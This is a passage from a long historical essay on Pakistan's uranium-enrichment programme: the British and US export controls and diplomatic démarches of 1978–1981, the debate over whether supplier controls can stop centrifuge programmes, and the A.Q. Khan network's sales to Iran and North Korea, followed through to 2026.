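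*Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113*, which reads like Emerson's own case, went further. It argued that Pakistan could have the inverters copied by an ordinary electronics manufacturer, since it already had similar ones from the earlier contract, full information about their design, and engineers trained to maintain and repair them. It added that cancelling the order would cost jobs in Britain and might expose Emerson to a claim for damages. Emerson had an obvious interest in the order going ahead, but the Foreign Office partly agreed with the paper. In *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), its officials accepted that Pakistan had the technology to produce inverters and that delay might be the best outcome available.

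Others thought the delay would be valuable. A note in *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) argued that Pakistan would need significantly longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them. But if Pakistan could place the same order in another country, this delay would not occur, and the British manufacturer would have been hurt for nothing. The Department of Industry had drawn up a list of possible suppliers, grouped by manufacturing capability and technology. The note recommended promptly approaching all the governments in the top two groups except Australia.

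Ministers decided to require an export licence for the inverters and refuse it. They wanted to explain the decision to Pakistan, but officials advised them in *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023) to present it as a general control and leave out their specific suspicions. Relations were already poor. Officials noted in *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023) that France had decided not to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

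The control took effect on 9 November 1978 and covered exports to every destination. In 1979 the government extended similar controls to parts, components and sub-assemblies, according to Hansard. A seller could otherwise have shipped the same equipment in pieces.

Later events suggest that the officials who expected a useful delay were right. *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) describes how Emerson told the Department of Energy in 1980 about a possible new order of inverters for Pakistan. The company had lost money on the Weargate contract and was willing to supply them, though it knew how the sale would look if it became public. The department asked for technical advice on the likely end use and discussed amending the control order, so the existing order may not have covered the new inverters.

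The simplest reading of Pakistan's return to a company whose last order the government had blocked is that, two years after the ban, Pakistan still wanted foreign inverters and did not have enough of them. Its buyers would have had little reason to go back if they could easily have had inverters made elsewhere. But they may have been asking several manufacturers at once, as they usually did, and the new order may have had an innocent purpose.

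### The démarches of 1978–1981

Britain could only ban its own exports, so in early November 1978 it sent a démarche, or formal diplomatic request, asking key members of the NSG to control inverters too. The British acknowledged a "potentially serious loophole", since the NSG's trigger list, like the older one, left out dual-use goods.

The United States followed on 4 November with a démarche to 12 governments. It mainly concerned the reprocessing plant at Chashma, which France had abandoned and Pakistan was secretly trying to finish, but it also mentioned the inverters. The Americans told the governments that Pakistan was working on the design of a nuclear explosive. The Wilson Center's summaries of the embassy cables give the following replies to the two campaigns.

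| Government | Reply in November 1978 |
|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | Surprised that Pakistan would try to finish Chashma or had a weapons programme |
| Netherlands | Wholly cooperative, but worried that developing countries would call the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory |
| Spain | Agreed on the need to "block all loopholes" |
| Sweden | Worried about the difficulty of controlling goods that were not on the trigger list |
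| Belgium | A diplomat thought Pakistan unlikely to give up what Bhutto had started |
| West Germany | A diplomat doubted that Pakistan had such intentions and considered German export controls more than adequate |

West Germany was the most serious problem, because Pakistan had already bought a significant amount of dual-use equipment there and the West German government was reluctant to risk its export business. British diplomats suspected that the Swedes would want more specific information than anyone could give them. To refuse a licence for an ordinary industrial product, any government needs a law that covers the product or good evidence about the buyer.

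The campaign also left out some countries that could have supplied inverters. Britain's list of assumed manufacturers included the Soviet Union, Israel, China and Brazil. Britain decided not to approach the Soviet Union because it was unsure whether the Soviet commitment to non-proliferation outweighed Soviet interests in Pakistan. The United States did not approach Israel, South Korea or Taiwan because it feared that some of them would refuse to cooperate or would tell the Pakistanis. The State Department did not believe that China would help Pakistan get nuclear weapons, but according to press reports from 2009, China had begun a nuclear assistance programme in 1976.

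The US government sent about 300 démarches between November 1978 and August 1981, or roughly two a week. Intelligence agencies reported Pakistani orders to officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), who then asked the exporting government to stop the sale. Williamson (1981) reviewed the results for ACDA in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*. One aim was to force Pakistan to make parts itself, which would slow the programme because the country was short of engineering and managerial skill.

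Williamson listed shipments from France, West Germany, Norway and Switzerland that the démarches had prevented. Switzerland stopped a supply of centrifuge rotors. France stopped a supply of bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors, although 1,000 got through either before or after that. West Germany halted exports of inverters, zirconium tubes and targets for making tritium, but only after a series of démarches. Williamson judged the campaign "relatively successful", more so for enrichment than for reprocessing, and ACDA claimed that tighter controls had set the enrichment programme back two years.

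ACDA was judging its own work, and its two-year figure is hard to verify because nobody can observe how fast KRL would have gone otherwise. The CIA was more pessimistic in December 1978, when it warned that the best efforts to thwart Pakistan had not been enough and that the country might still get the main missing components for its plant. But that warning came only a month after the first démarches, so it reflects the purchases of 1975 to 1978 more than the campaign. The stopped shipments are better evidence than either judgement, and they make some delay likely.

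Before 1992, Western intelligence agencies put Pakistan's enrichment capacity at between 9,000 and 15,000 SWU a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. At about 5,000 SWU per bomb, that was enough to make HEU for two or three bombs a year. A two-year delay would therefore have left Pakistan with enough HEU for roughly four to six fewer bombs by then, provided that KRL had not made up the lost time.

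Britain wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to add dual-use goods to its control lists, but for years the other members would not agree, so Britain and the United States had to persuade them case by case. The 1984 clarification of the older trigger list concerned equipment specially made for centrifuges. The NSG adopted a separate dual-use list only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

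### Can supplier controls stop a centrifuge programme?

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT professor who once advised the State Department on non-proliferation, thinks governments rely far too much on controls of this kind. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) builds on his view that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge unaided, adding that a secret programme is extremely hard to detect. If both claims are true, a government that wants centrifuges can get them however well suppliers cooperate on controls, and other governments would do better to address its reasons for wanting a bomb.

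Kemp's evidence is mostly historical. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp says that machine tools and engineering skills that had once been rare became common in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

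The opposing view is that imperfect controls are still worth having. American officials in the late 1970s held that even if they could not halt Pakistan's programme, they could delay it and raise its costs. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic reading of Kemp, notes that the reliance on controls has divided American specialists since 1945 and presents his conclusion as a case for shifting policy away from them.

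Pakistan's case offers some support to both sides of the debate over export controls. The United States and Britain knew what Khan Research Laboratories was trying to buy, had daily help from intelligence agencies and could put pressure on most of the suppliers. Pakistan still had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s. If controls could not stop a poor country under those conditions, they are unlikely to stop a richer one that has made its own centrifuges from the start.

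However, Pakistan acted as if it needed imports. It paid for tubes it did not need and kept looking for foreign inverters after Britain and then West Germany had cut off supplies. Kemp could answer that KRL was copying fairly advanced European machines, and that a simpler design would have needed fewer imported parts. He may be right, but starting again would have taken time, and the démarches were meant to cause delay.

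It is also unclear how well Kemp's other cases apply to Pakistan. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges independently, but both had strong industries. Union Carbide's analysts had put Sweden in their most capable class and Pakistan in their least capable one. If Kemp is right that the barrier disappeared gradually during the 1970s and 1980s, it was still partly in place while Pakistan was building its plant. His argument may be stronger for a country starting now than for KRL in 1976.

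Iraq is the clearest example of export controls failing to prevent purchases. In 1987 it bought part of a German company, H+H Metalform, which then supplied its missile and centrifuge programmes with equipment and expertise, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a partner of URENCO, gave Iraq blueprints and design knowledge. Intelligence analysts had noticed Iraqi purchasing agents in the 1980s but learned the full extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. At a Wilson Center event, David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security credited the war, not inspectors or export controls.

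Despite all this help, Iraq was still planning its first cascade of 500 machines for 1996. Libya later bought far more from Khan's network but never got a plant running, so equipment and drawings were evidently not enough. Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as the exceptions to his rule, held back by their own politics and bureaucracy because they did not know how to run a research programme.

He also concedes that barriers to technology can make those internal weaknesses worse. ACDA tried something similar in 1978, when it set out to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers and managers. Controls should therefore do the most damage to badly organised programmes. But KRL was not badly organised. It had working prototypes within two and a half years of Khan's return.

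Both sides could probably accept that controls slow a programme down but rarely end it. The length of the delay depends heavily on when the refusals begin. The 1978 paper arguing Emerson's case relied on the fact that Pakistan already had inverters, design information and trained engineers, all because of the earlier contract. A refusal in 1976 would have denied Pakistan that start. British officials already suspected a centrifuge plant, but they had no law that let them refuse.

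## Centrifuge designs and parts sold to Iran

By the mid-1980s Khan had a working enrichment plant and a circle of foreign traders who knew how to equip one. They could offer the same goods to other governments without having to learn much more. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how the import operation slowly grew into one that exported whole centrifuges, the means to make them and bomb designs. In the late 1980s Khan and his colleagues published articles in technical journals, possibly as advertising, that expressed contempt for Western controls and included details of centrifuge assembly that Western governments treated as secret.

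The traders wanted money, but Khan gave other reasons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*, he reportedly told Pakistani investigators that he had hoped to draw attention away from Pakistan's programme and to help other Muslim countries. The first reason made some sense in the late 1980s, when American pressure on Pakistan was growing. The second fits Iran and Libya but not North Korea, and it is hard to reconcile with the poor quality of what he sold Iran. Musharraf blamed greed, and Khan reportedly made more than $100 million from Libya alone. Money was probably a large part of his motive, but he was also genuinely hostile to Western controls and had said so in print long before he needed an excuse.

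### The 1987 offer

Iran turned to the black market after failing elsewhere. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007), Iranian officials said that about $10 billion in nuclear contracts with Western suppliers had collapsed after the 1979 revolution and that attempts to revive the programme with other partners had mostly failed. On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the state nuclear agency, wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuge technology and asked for full confidentiality. The prime minister endorsed the plan on 5 March.

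According to the best-known account, a Washington Post article relayed by Dawn, Khan's associates met Iranian officials in a Dubai office in 1987, while Iran was at war with Iraq. Rediff, summarising the same article, reported that three Iranian officials attended, along with a German supplier and Mohammad Farooq, a Sri Lankan businessman. Farooq's nephew, B. S. A. Tahir, later became Khan's partner.

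There is firmer evidence for the offer itself. Iran showed inspectors a handwritten page on 12 January 2005, according to Arms Control Wonk's *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (2005). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists its contents:

- a disassembled centrifuge, with drawings and specifications
- drawings and calculations for a complete plant
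- materials for 2,000 centrifuges
- supporting equipment and a full set of workshop tools
- the capability to turn enriched uranium gas into metal and cast it

At 2 SWU per machine, 2,000 centrifuges could make enough HEU for one bomb in about fifteen months. The equipment for casting uranium metal suggested a weapons purpose more directly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* explains that some power reactors use uranium metal as fuel, but Iran had no such reactors.

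Iran said it had taken only drawings and some parts of one or two centrifuges from the network, and had bought several other items on the list directly from other suppliers. It denied pursuing the casting equipment, but it had a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, which it said the network had supplied without being asked. The IAEA found no sign that Iran had acted on the document.

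By November 2007 the agency had concluded that Iran's account of the 1987 purchase was consistent with its other information, though it had still not identified who wrote the handwritten page. This finding did not confirm the account, and much of the other information came from interviews with Iranian officials and members of the network, who all had reasons to play down what had changed hands. Khan later gave a very different version in writing, claiming that Iran had tried to buy finished bombs at the end of the 1980s and that Pakistan had instead given it bomb-related drawings, centrifuge parts and a list of suppliers. Sources still disagree about whether Pakistani generals approved the sales, and Khan had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

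### The second deal and the P-2 drawings

Iran claimed to have had no contact with the network between the 1987 purchase and 1993. According to Laufer's chronology, deliveries reportedly began in 1989, which would make that claim false, but the IAEA found nothing in Iran's purchasing records that contradicted the claim. Later events are better documented. The table compares Iran's account with the agency's findings, which come from its 2007 report and its earlier *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004).

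| Event | Iran's account | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|---|
| New offer in 1993 | The network approached an Iranian company on its own initiative | Could not confirm this; members of the network gave conflicting accounts |
| Parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges and a second set of P-1 drawings | Two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996 | Interviews with some network members matched Iran's information on deliveries; Libya had originally ordered most of the items |
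| P-2 drawings | The network handed them over in Dubai in 1996 to make up for poor P-1 parts | Key members of the network confirmed this |
| No work on the P-2 before 2002 | The AEOI lacked the skills | Sceptical in 2004; by 2007, no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts in those years |

The date of the second shipment is uncertain, because Iran also told the IAEA that its shipping documents covered deliveries in 1994 and 1995. Malaysian police, who questioned Tahir, reported that Khan had asked him to send two containers of P-1 centrifuges to Iran. According to the Acronym Institute, the police found that the components sold for millions of dollars. Albright and Hinderstein point out that Pakistan had by then replaced its P-1s with P-2s, so Khan was selling surplus.

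The surplus parts were of poor quality. Iran reported thirteen official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and said those after 1996 dealt with the quality of the parts and technical questions about running the machines. In 1997 the network replaced a batch of faulty bellows. It also compensated Iran with P-2 drawings, which cost less than replacement parts because the network could copy them for almost nothing and still sell them to someone else.

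The drawings then apparently sat unused for about six years. In 2002 the AEOI hired a private company to develop a P-2, and its owner decided that Iran could not make the original rotor. He designed a simpler one and built seven within about a year. The IAEA doubted that he could have worked so quickly if Iran had done no earlier work on the design.

His attempts to buy magnets raised further doubts. He asked a European trader about 4,000 and hinted at much larger orders, later saying the hint was meant to get a better price. A Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that orders of that size suggested more than a small research project. He obtained 150 magnets, and the IAEA reported that suppliers had cancelled his orders for tens of thousands more.

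### How uranium traces exposed the source

Iran at first tried to hide that it had bought centrifuge designs and parts. In February 2003, after press reports had exposed the site, it acknowledged it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz. Iranian officials said their research had started only in 1997 and had relied on published information and computer simulation. The IAEA's centrifuge experts concluded that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way. According to Albright and Hinderstein, inspectors had recognised a Dutch design with distinctive modifications.

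Iran also kept inspectors out of the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, where it had secretly tested centrifuges. It removed the equipment and renovated part of the building before letting them take samples in August 2003. Samples from the workshop and from Natanz still contained particles of highly enriched uranium.

A centrifuge that has handled enriched uranium can keep microscopic traces of it, and a laboratory can measure how enriched each particle is. Iran therefore had to explain traces of highly enriched uranium that it denied making. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Ali-Akbar Salehi, blamed contamination of equipment that Iran had bought many years earlier, which meant admitting that Iran had foreign suppliers. China Daily's *UN finds uranium at Iran nuclear plant* (2003) reports that he said Iran could not name the country of origin because the equipment had come through intermediaries.

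According to the Arms Control Association, Khan wrote to his Iranian clients urging them to destroy some of their facilities and to tell inspectors that their Pakistani contacts were dead. On 21 October 2003 Iran instead gave the IAEA what it called a full picture of its nuclear activities, and admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas. Diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Pakistan Atomic Link Seen* said that the technology was identical to Pakistan's.

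Iran left the P-2 centrifuge drawings out of what it had presented as a full account of its nuclear program. It acknowledged them in January 2004, after further questions from inspectors, who were also examining Libya's purchases. "They bought the same stuff from the same people," a diplomat said in Reuters' *New Iranian Nuke Secrets Revealed* (2004).

Matching the particles to Pakistan took longer. Diplomats said that Pakistan had refused to provide samples of its weapon-grade uranium for comparison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure*. In the meantime the IAEA took about 300 samples in Iran and found several patterns that favoured Iran's explanation:

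- Imported parts carried both HEU and low-enriched uranium, while Iranian-made parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium.
- Samples from the imported parts and the Kalaye workshop included particles enriched to about 70 percent, but almost no depleted uranium. Enrichment produces depleted uranium as waste, so its absence suggests that the HEU came from elsewhere.
- A component of the Natanz pilot plant contained particles enriched to 54 percent before the plant had started operating.

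The evidence was still incomplete. In November 2004 the agency wrote that some of the HEU did not appear to come from the country that had supplied most of the parts. It had also taken samples from warehouses abroad where Iran said the network had stored the parts. Later analysis found no nuclear material in those samples.

In August 2005, *No Proof Found of Iran Arms Program* (Linzer, 2005) reported that scientists from the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia had studied the inspectors' data for nine months and traced the bomb-grade particles to contaminated Pakistani equipment. This finding removed the most striking evidence that Iran had made HEU itself, and it tied Iran's machines to Pakistan more firmly than a shared design could. However, the IAEA was still analysing the origin of the low-enriched particles and some of the HEU that November.

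### From the IR-1 to newer machines

Iran called its version of the P-1 the IR-1 and struggled with it for more than a decade. It assigned only three researchers to the work from 1987 to 1993. Iran said it could not make reliable centrifuges until the end of the 1990s, and the questions its engineers asked the network support this. The engineers first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999. By 2002 they had tested up to 19 machines with the gas, and construction at Natanz was under way.

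Running many machines together took longer still, partly because Iran shut down its first large cascade in November 2003 during negotiations over its programme. In early 2006 the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Report Raises More Suspicions* quoted an official familiar with the investigation, who predicted that Iran would learn to run the machines "sooner or later". According to the Los Angeles Times (2006), Iran had one cascade of 164 machines at its pilot plant that June and plans for 50,000 to 60,000 centrifuges.

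By November 2007 the IAEA had counted 18 such cascades in the main plant, or 2,952 centrifuges. In theory that was enough to make HEU for one bomb a year, but Iran was enriching uranium slowly and to reactor level. Since February it had fed in about 1,240 kilograms of uranium gas containing roughly 840 kilograms of uranium, while one bomb would take about 5.6 tonnes.

That same month Iran told the agency that it was testing a new generation of centrifuge, still without uranium gas. It later installed several models of its own that were more productive than the IR-1 it had started with.

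### How many years the network saved

Albright and Hinderstein write that the network's help let Iran skip many difficult research steps, but they do not estimate how many years this saved. A comparison with Pakistan suggests that the drawings alone did not save much time. Khan's laboratory had working prototypes within two and a half years, while Iran took twelve years to go from its first drawings to its first test with uranium gas.

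Much of that gap reflects how little effort Iran made. It kept the project small until 1997, and then had successful tests within two or three years, about as fast as Pakistan. The P-2 drawings also went unused until Iran had a contractor who could use them. The designs became useful once Iran had people with enough tacit knowledge to work from them, and some of that knowledge probably came from the thirteen meetings.

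Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that knowledge of American work would save an intermediate country about two years. If Iran in the 1990s was roughly comparable, a reasonable estimate is that the drawings saved it two or three years, and the parts and advice perhaps a little more. The poor quality of the parts would have cancelled some of that saving.

This estimate assumes that Iran could have built centrifuges alone, as Kemp's research on other countries suggests. The IAEA's experts rejected Iran's claim to have reached the level of Natanz without outside designs, but Iran might have been able to build a simpler machine more slowly. If not, it would have had no centrifuge programme without the network. It seems more likely that the network saved Iran a few years, because Iran later solved problems left by the network's parts.

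### Iran's programme in late 2026

Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At that level, nearly all the work of reaching weapon grade is done because so little uranium-238 is left to remove. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

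Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. These dates come from the IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

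Iran had only just declared the Isfahan plant. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and have never been inside. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency as saying it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and that attacks again hit nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting the programme never got going. In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any damaged site since June 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *IAEA*. He added that these observations were no substitute for access and that the agency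 could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching.

The IAEA also cannot account for the uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* puts the missing uranium at 440.9 kilograms of HEU and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. In June 2026 Grossi described a widespread impression that the HEU was still near Isfahan. The agency cannot rule out diversion. That is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, but it leaves other governments uncertain about material that a small hidden plant could quickly enrich to weapon grade. Iran would also depend much less on foreign traders for such a plant than it did in 1987, because it has long made its own centrifuge parts.

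Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but none of the bombed sites. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. On 18 November Grossi said that Iran now made the inspectors' return conditional on a wider political agreement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

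## North Korea, and how far the Pakistani state took part

North Korea was the only one of Khan's three known customers that could offer weapons in return. It had become a leading exporter of ballistic missiles in the 1980s, and Pakistan wanted missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead to Indian cities. KRL built missiles as well as centrifuges, so Khan could deal with the North Koreans on both. Pakistan's leaders have more to explain about North Korea than about the other two customers, because governments, not private traders, buy ballistic missiles.

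### The missile trade

Pakistani and North Korean engineers got to know each other in the mid-1980s, when both countries were helping Iran in its war with Iraq. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2006 report *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Pakistani officials went to see a prototype of North Korea's medium-range No Dong missile in 1992 and returned for a flight test in 1993. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto reportedly spent a day in Pyongyang that December. Many analysts believe missile sales were on the agenda, though she denied it.

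Estimates of what Pakistan bought vary. According to one report, it bought 5 to 12 sets of missile parts between 1994 and 1997, which North Korea denied. Many observers believe that Pakistan also received 12 to 25 complete missiles in the late 1990s. KRL's version of the missile, the Ghauri, first flew in April 1998 and had a range of 1,500 kilometres.

Pakistan was short of money to pay for all this. In 1996 its foreign currency reserves were $773 million, enough for about three weeks of imports, and it needed help from the International Monetary Fund to avoid defaulting on its debts. But it had centrifuges, and North Korea had a reason to want them. North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States, the Agreed Framework, dealt mainly with plutonium, and a centrifuge plant is much harder to find than a reactor. Both sides therefore had a motive to barter, but that does not prove they did.

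Intelligence agencies noticed regular flights from North Korea to Pakistan at the end of 1997 and counted about nine a month in early 1998. Khan apparently visited North Korea 13 times. Missile business could explain all these flights and visits, so they are weak evidence of nuclear sales, though they would have been excellent cover for such sales.

### What North Korea received

North Korea's interest in centrifuges predates the missile deals. In 1987 it reportedly received a small furnace from Leybold, a West German company. Furnaces of this kind are useful for making centrifuge rotors but have many other uses. Pollack, an arms control specialist, writes in the Playboy article *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) that Khan reportedly told a Pakistani general that he had supplied the North Koreans in the 1980s, but that they could not use what they bought. A larger deal took shape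 in the mid-1990s. Khan later admitted sending centrifuges and other equipment as partial payment for missiles.

Accounts of the quantity differ enormously.

| Source | What Khan or Pakistan sent |
|---|---|
| Khan's letter of December 2003 | "Some drawings and machines" |
| A Pakistani official involved in investigating Khan | P-1 components, which North Korea ordered from 1997 to 2000 |
| Western officials, in a press report | A complete design package for a rotor assembly |
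| A Japanese press report | 2,000 to 3,000 rotors |
| Musharraf's 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire* | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, including some of Pakistan's most advanced |

Two dozen centrifuges, each producing 2 SWU a year, would take about a century to make enough HEU for one bomb, so they would have been useful only as models to copy. With 3,000 rotors, North Korea could have equipped a plant that made enough HEU for at least one bomb a year.

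Later events fit the smaller number better. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001. A country that already had thousands of finished rotors would have had less urgent need of them. But Musharraf had an interest in keeping the figure low, and nobody outside Pakistan has checked it against KRL's stock.

He also wrote that in 1999 he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts had come to Pakistan disguised as missile engineers and were getting secret briefings. If the report was right, the briefings may have been as useful as the machines, because the North Koreans could learn from people who ran a working plant, while Iran's engineers could ask the network technical questions only at occasional meetings.

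In January 2004 a North Korean vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, told an unofficial American delegation that his country had no highly enriched uranium (HEU) programme and had never admitted to one. The next month the CIA's director, George Tenet, told the Senate that North Korea was pursuing a production-scale programme based on Khan's technology. The CIA had earlier estimated that a plant under construction could make enough HEU for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. By late 2006 few observers thought such a plant was running, and American intelligence officials did not know where it was.

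### From the 2010 hall to the plants of 2026

In November 2010 North Korean officials showed a centrifuge hall at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They said it held 2,000 centrifuges, had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year and made reactor fuel. Hecker could not verify any of this on a short visit. Pollack notes that the machines resembled the P-2. The claimed output supports this, since 4 SWU a year per machine is about twice what an early design could produce.

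The hall disproved North Korea's claim to have no enrichment programme, but not its narrower claim that it had never bought enrichment technology. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) records both the narrower claim and Khan's admission to the contrary. Similarity between centrifuges is weaker evidence than the uranium particles that linked Iran's parts to Pakistan. Inspectors have never been able to take comparable samples in North Korea's enrichment plants, and they have had no access to the country since 2009.

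North Korea now has at least three enrichment buildings, two at Yongbyon and one at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Satellite images suggest that construction of the second Yongbyon plant began in December 2024, according to *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026). In June 2026, state media published a photograph of Kim Jong Un walking between that plant's rows of centrifuges and reported that it used "more sophisticated technologies".

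The IAEA identified the building by comparing such photographs with satellite images. Its report of 28 August, summarised by ExchangeMonitor (2026), estimated that the two floors could hold up to 28 cascades and found signs that an annex at Kangson had started operating in January. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that an extension to the original plant, under construction since mid-September, was complete on the outside by late October. Grossi announced this on 18 November, and AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) describes the extension as part of a continuing expansion in the production of weapon-grade material.

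VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, estimated North Korea's total capacity in June at 90,900 SWU a year, enough to produce about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade HEU. These figures come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). At 25 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for fifteen bombs a year. The capacity is more than eleven times what Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. The estimate is based on the size of buildings and on pictures that North Korea chose to release, so it could be much too high or much too low.

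Khan's help probably mattered less for the newer plants than for the 2010 hall. By the time North Korea built the newer plants, it had been working on centrifuges for more than twenty years and could make enough to fill whole buildings, so it no longer needed samples from a foreign supplier.

### Khan's changing story

There are three explanations for the sales: Khan acted alone, senior officers approved them or took money, or the sales were state policy. Khan supported the first two at different times and also blamed foreigners. Pollack collected most of Khan's statements.

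| When | Whom Khan blamed |
|---|---|
| December 2003, in a letter to his wife | Senior generals, one of whom had accepted $3 million from North Korea through Khan and then told him to send drawings and machines |
| February 2004, on television | Himself; he said that no official had ever authorised the sales |
| After Musharraf's power weakened | Others as well; he said that a military agency had drafted the confession on Musharraf's orders |
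| By 2012 | The foreign traders, above all Mohammad Farooq, whom he called a thief, a blackmailer and a CIA agent |

Each of Khan's versions suited his position at the time. He read the confession while in detention, a day before his pardon. Once he could speak more freely, he had a reputation to repair, and Farooq was no longer alive to respond.

The December letter deserves more weight than the others. Khan wrote it before the government detained him, on the day a newspaper reported the arrest of senior KRL managers. He also noted in the margin that he "must have got money", $1 million, for the Iranian sale, and people inventing a defence seldom add that they took payment. But he meant the letter for others as well as his wife. In it he told her how to get his story to sympathetic journalists if the government turned on him, so it was partly a threat.

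In early 2004, Khan gave investigators a different excuse. He wrote that he had never believed Iran or Libya could master the technology. He reasoned that selling centrifuges to North Korea did no harm because the country already had plutonium bombs.

### Did Khan act alone?

Pakistan's government has maintained that Khan sold the technology for his own gain and that neither his military nor civilian superiors knew. Some of the evidence fits this account. Nobody outside KRL supervised the laboratory closely, and Khan could order more than it needed and keep or resell the rest. Investigators from the National Accountability Bureau, Pakistan's anti-corruption agency, found that he owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in banks in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. In 2000 the Inter-Services Intelligence agency (ISI) raided a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea, and found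 nothing. The government is unlikely to have searched the plane if it had ordered the cargo, unless officials staged the raid to satisfy Washington, or one branch of the state was keeping secrets from another.

Khan was also too powerful for officials to control easily. In *The Battle of the Khans*, Krepon (2012) describes the rivalry between KRL and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. General Zia, the military ruler until 1988, encouraged it by favouring one and then the other. When the army chief put the commission in charge of the 1998 nuclear tests, Khan protested until he and a few of his staff were given a place at them. The commission worked on solid-fuelled missiles and KRL on liquid-fuelled ones like the No Dong, so a missile deal with North Korea would help Khan against his rivals. He could have arranged a barter for that reason without being ordered to.

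James Lawler, a former CIA officer who led the operation against the network, has described how Musharraf reacted when Tenet confronted him with the evidence. Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025) takes its title from Musharraf's reported words about Khan. Musharraf admits in his memoir that he suspected Khan by 1999, so the dealings with North Korea cannot have been a complete surprise to him. He may have been angry about the extent of the sales, or that the Americans had proof.

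That admission is also the best reason to reject Pakistan's official position as stated. Khan's superiors had at least a serious warning in 1999 but left him in charge of KRL until March 2001. Musharraf's public statements are another reason for doubt. In 2002 he assured Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, that Pakistan was not helping North Korea's nuclear programme. In February 2004 an interviewer recorded that Pakistan's investigation had found transfers only to Iran and Libya, although Pakistani officials had named North Korea as a recipient earlier that month. Two years later Musharraf wrote about the sales to North Korea in his book.

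### Officers who approved or took money

The most specific evidence that a general took a bribe is a letter to Khan that the Washington Post published in 2011. It is dated 1998 and apparently signed by a senior North Korean official. The letter refers to a payment of $3 million to an army chief and a smaller one to another general, and asks Khan to hand over the agreed documents and components. Both generals denied receiving anything, and Pakistani officials called the letter a forgery.

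The 1998 letter gives the same sum as Khan's own letter to his wife, but neither can corroborate the other until somebody establishes where the 1998 letter came from. The Post got it from Simon Henderson, a British journalist, who had it from Khan. It is strong evidence if it is real, but if Khan forged it, he would naturally have used the figure he had already given his wife.

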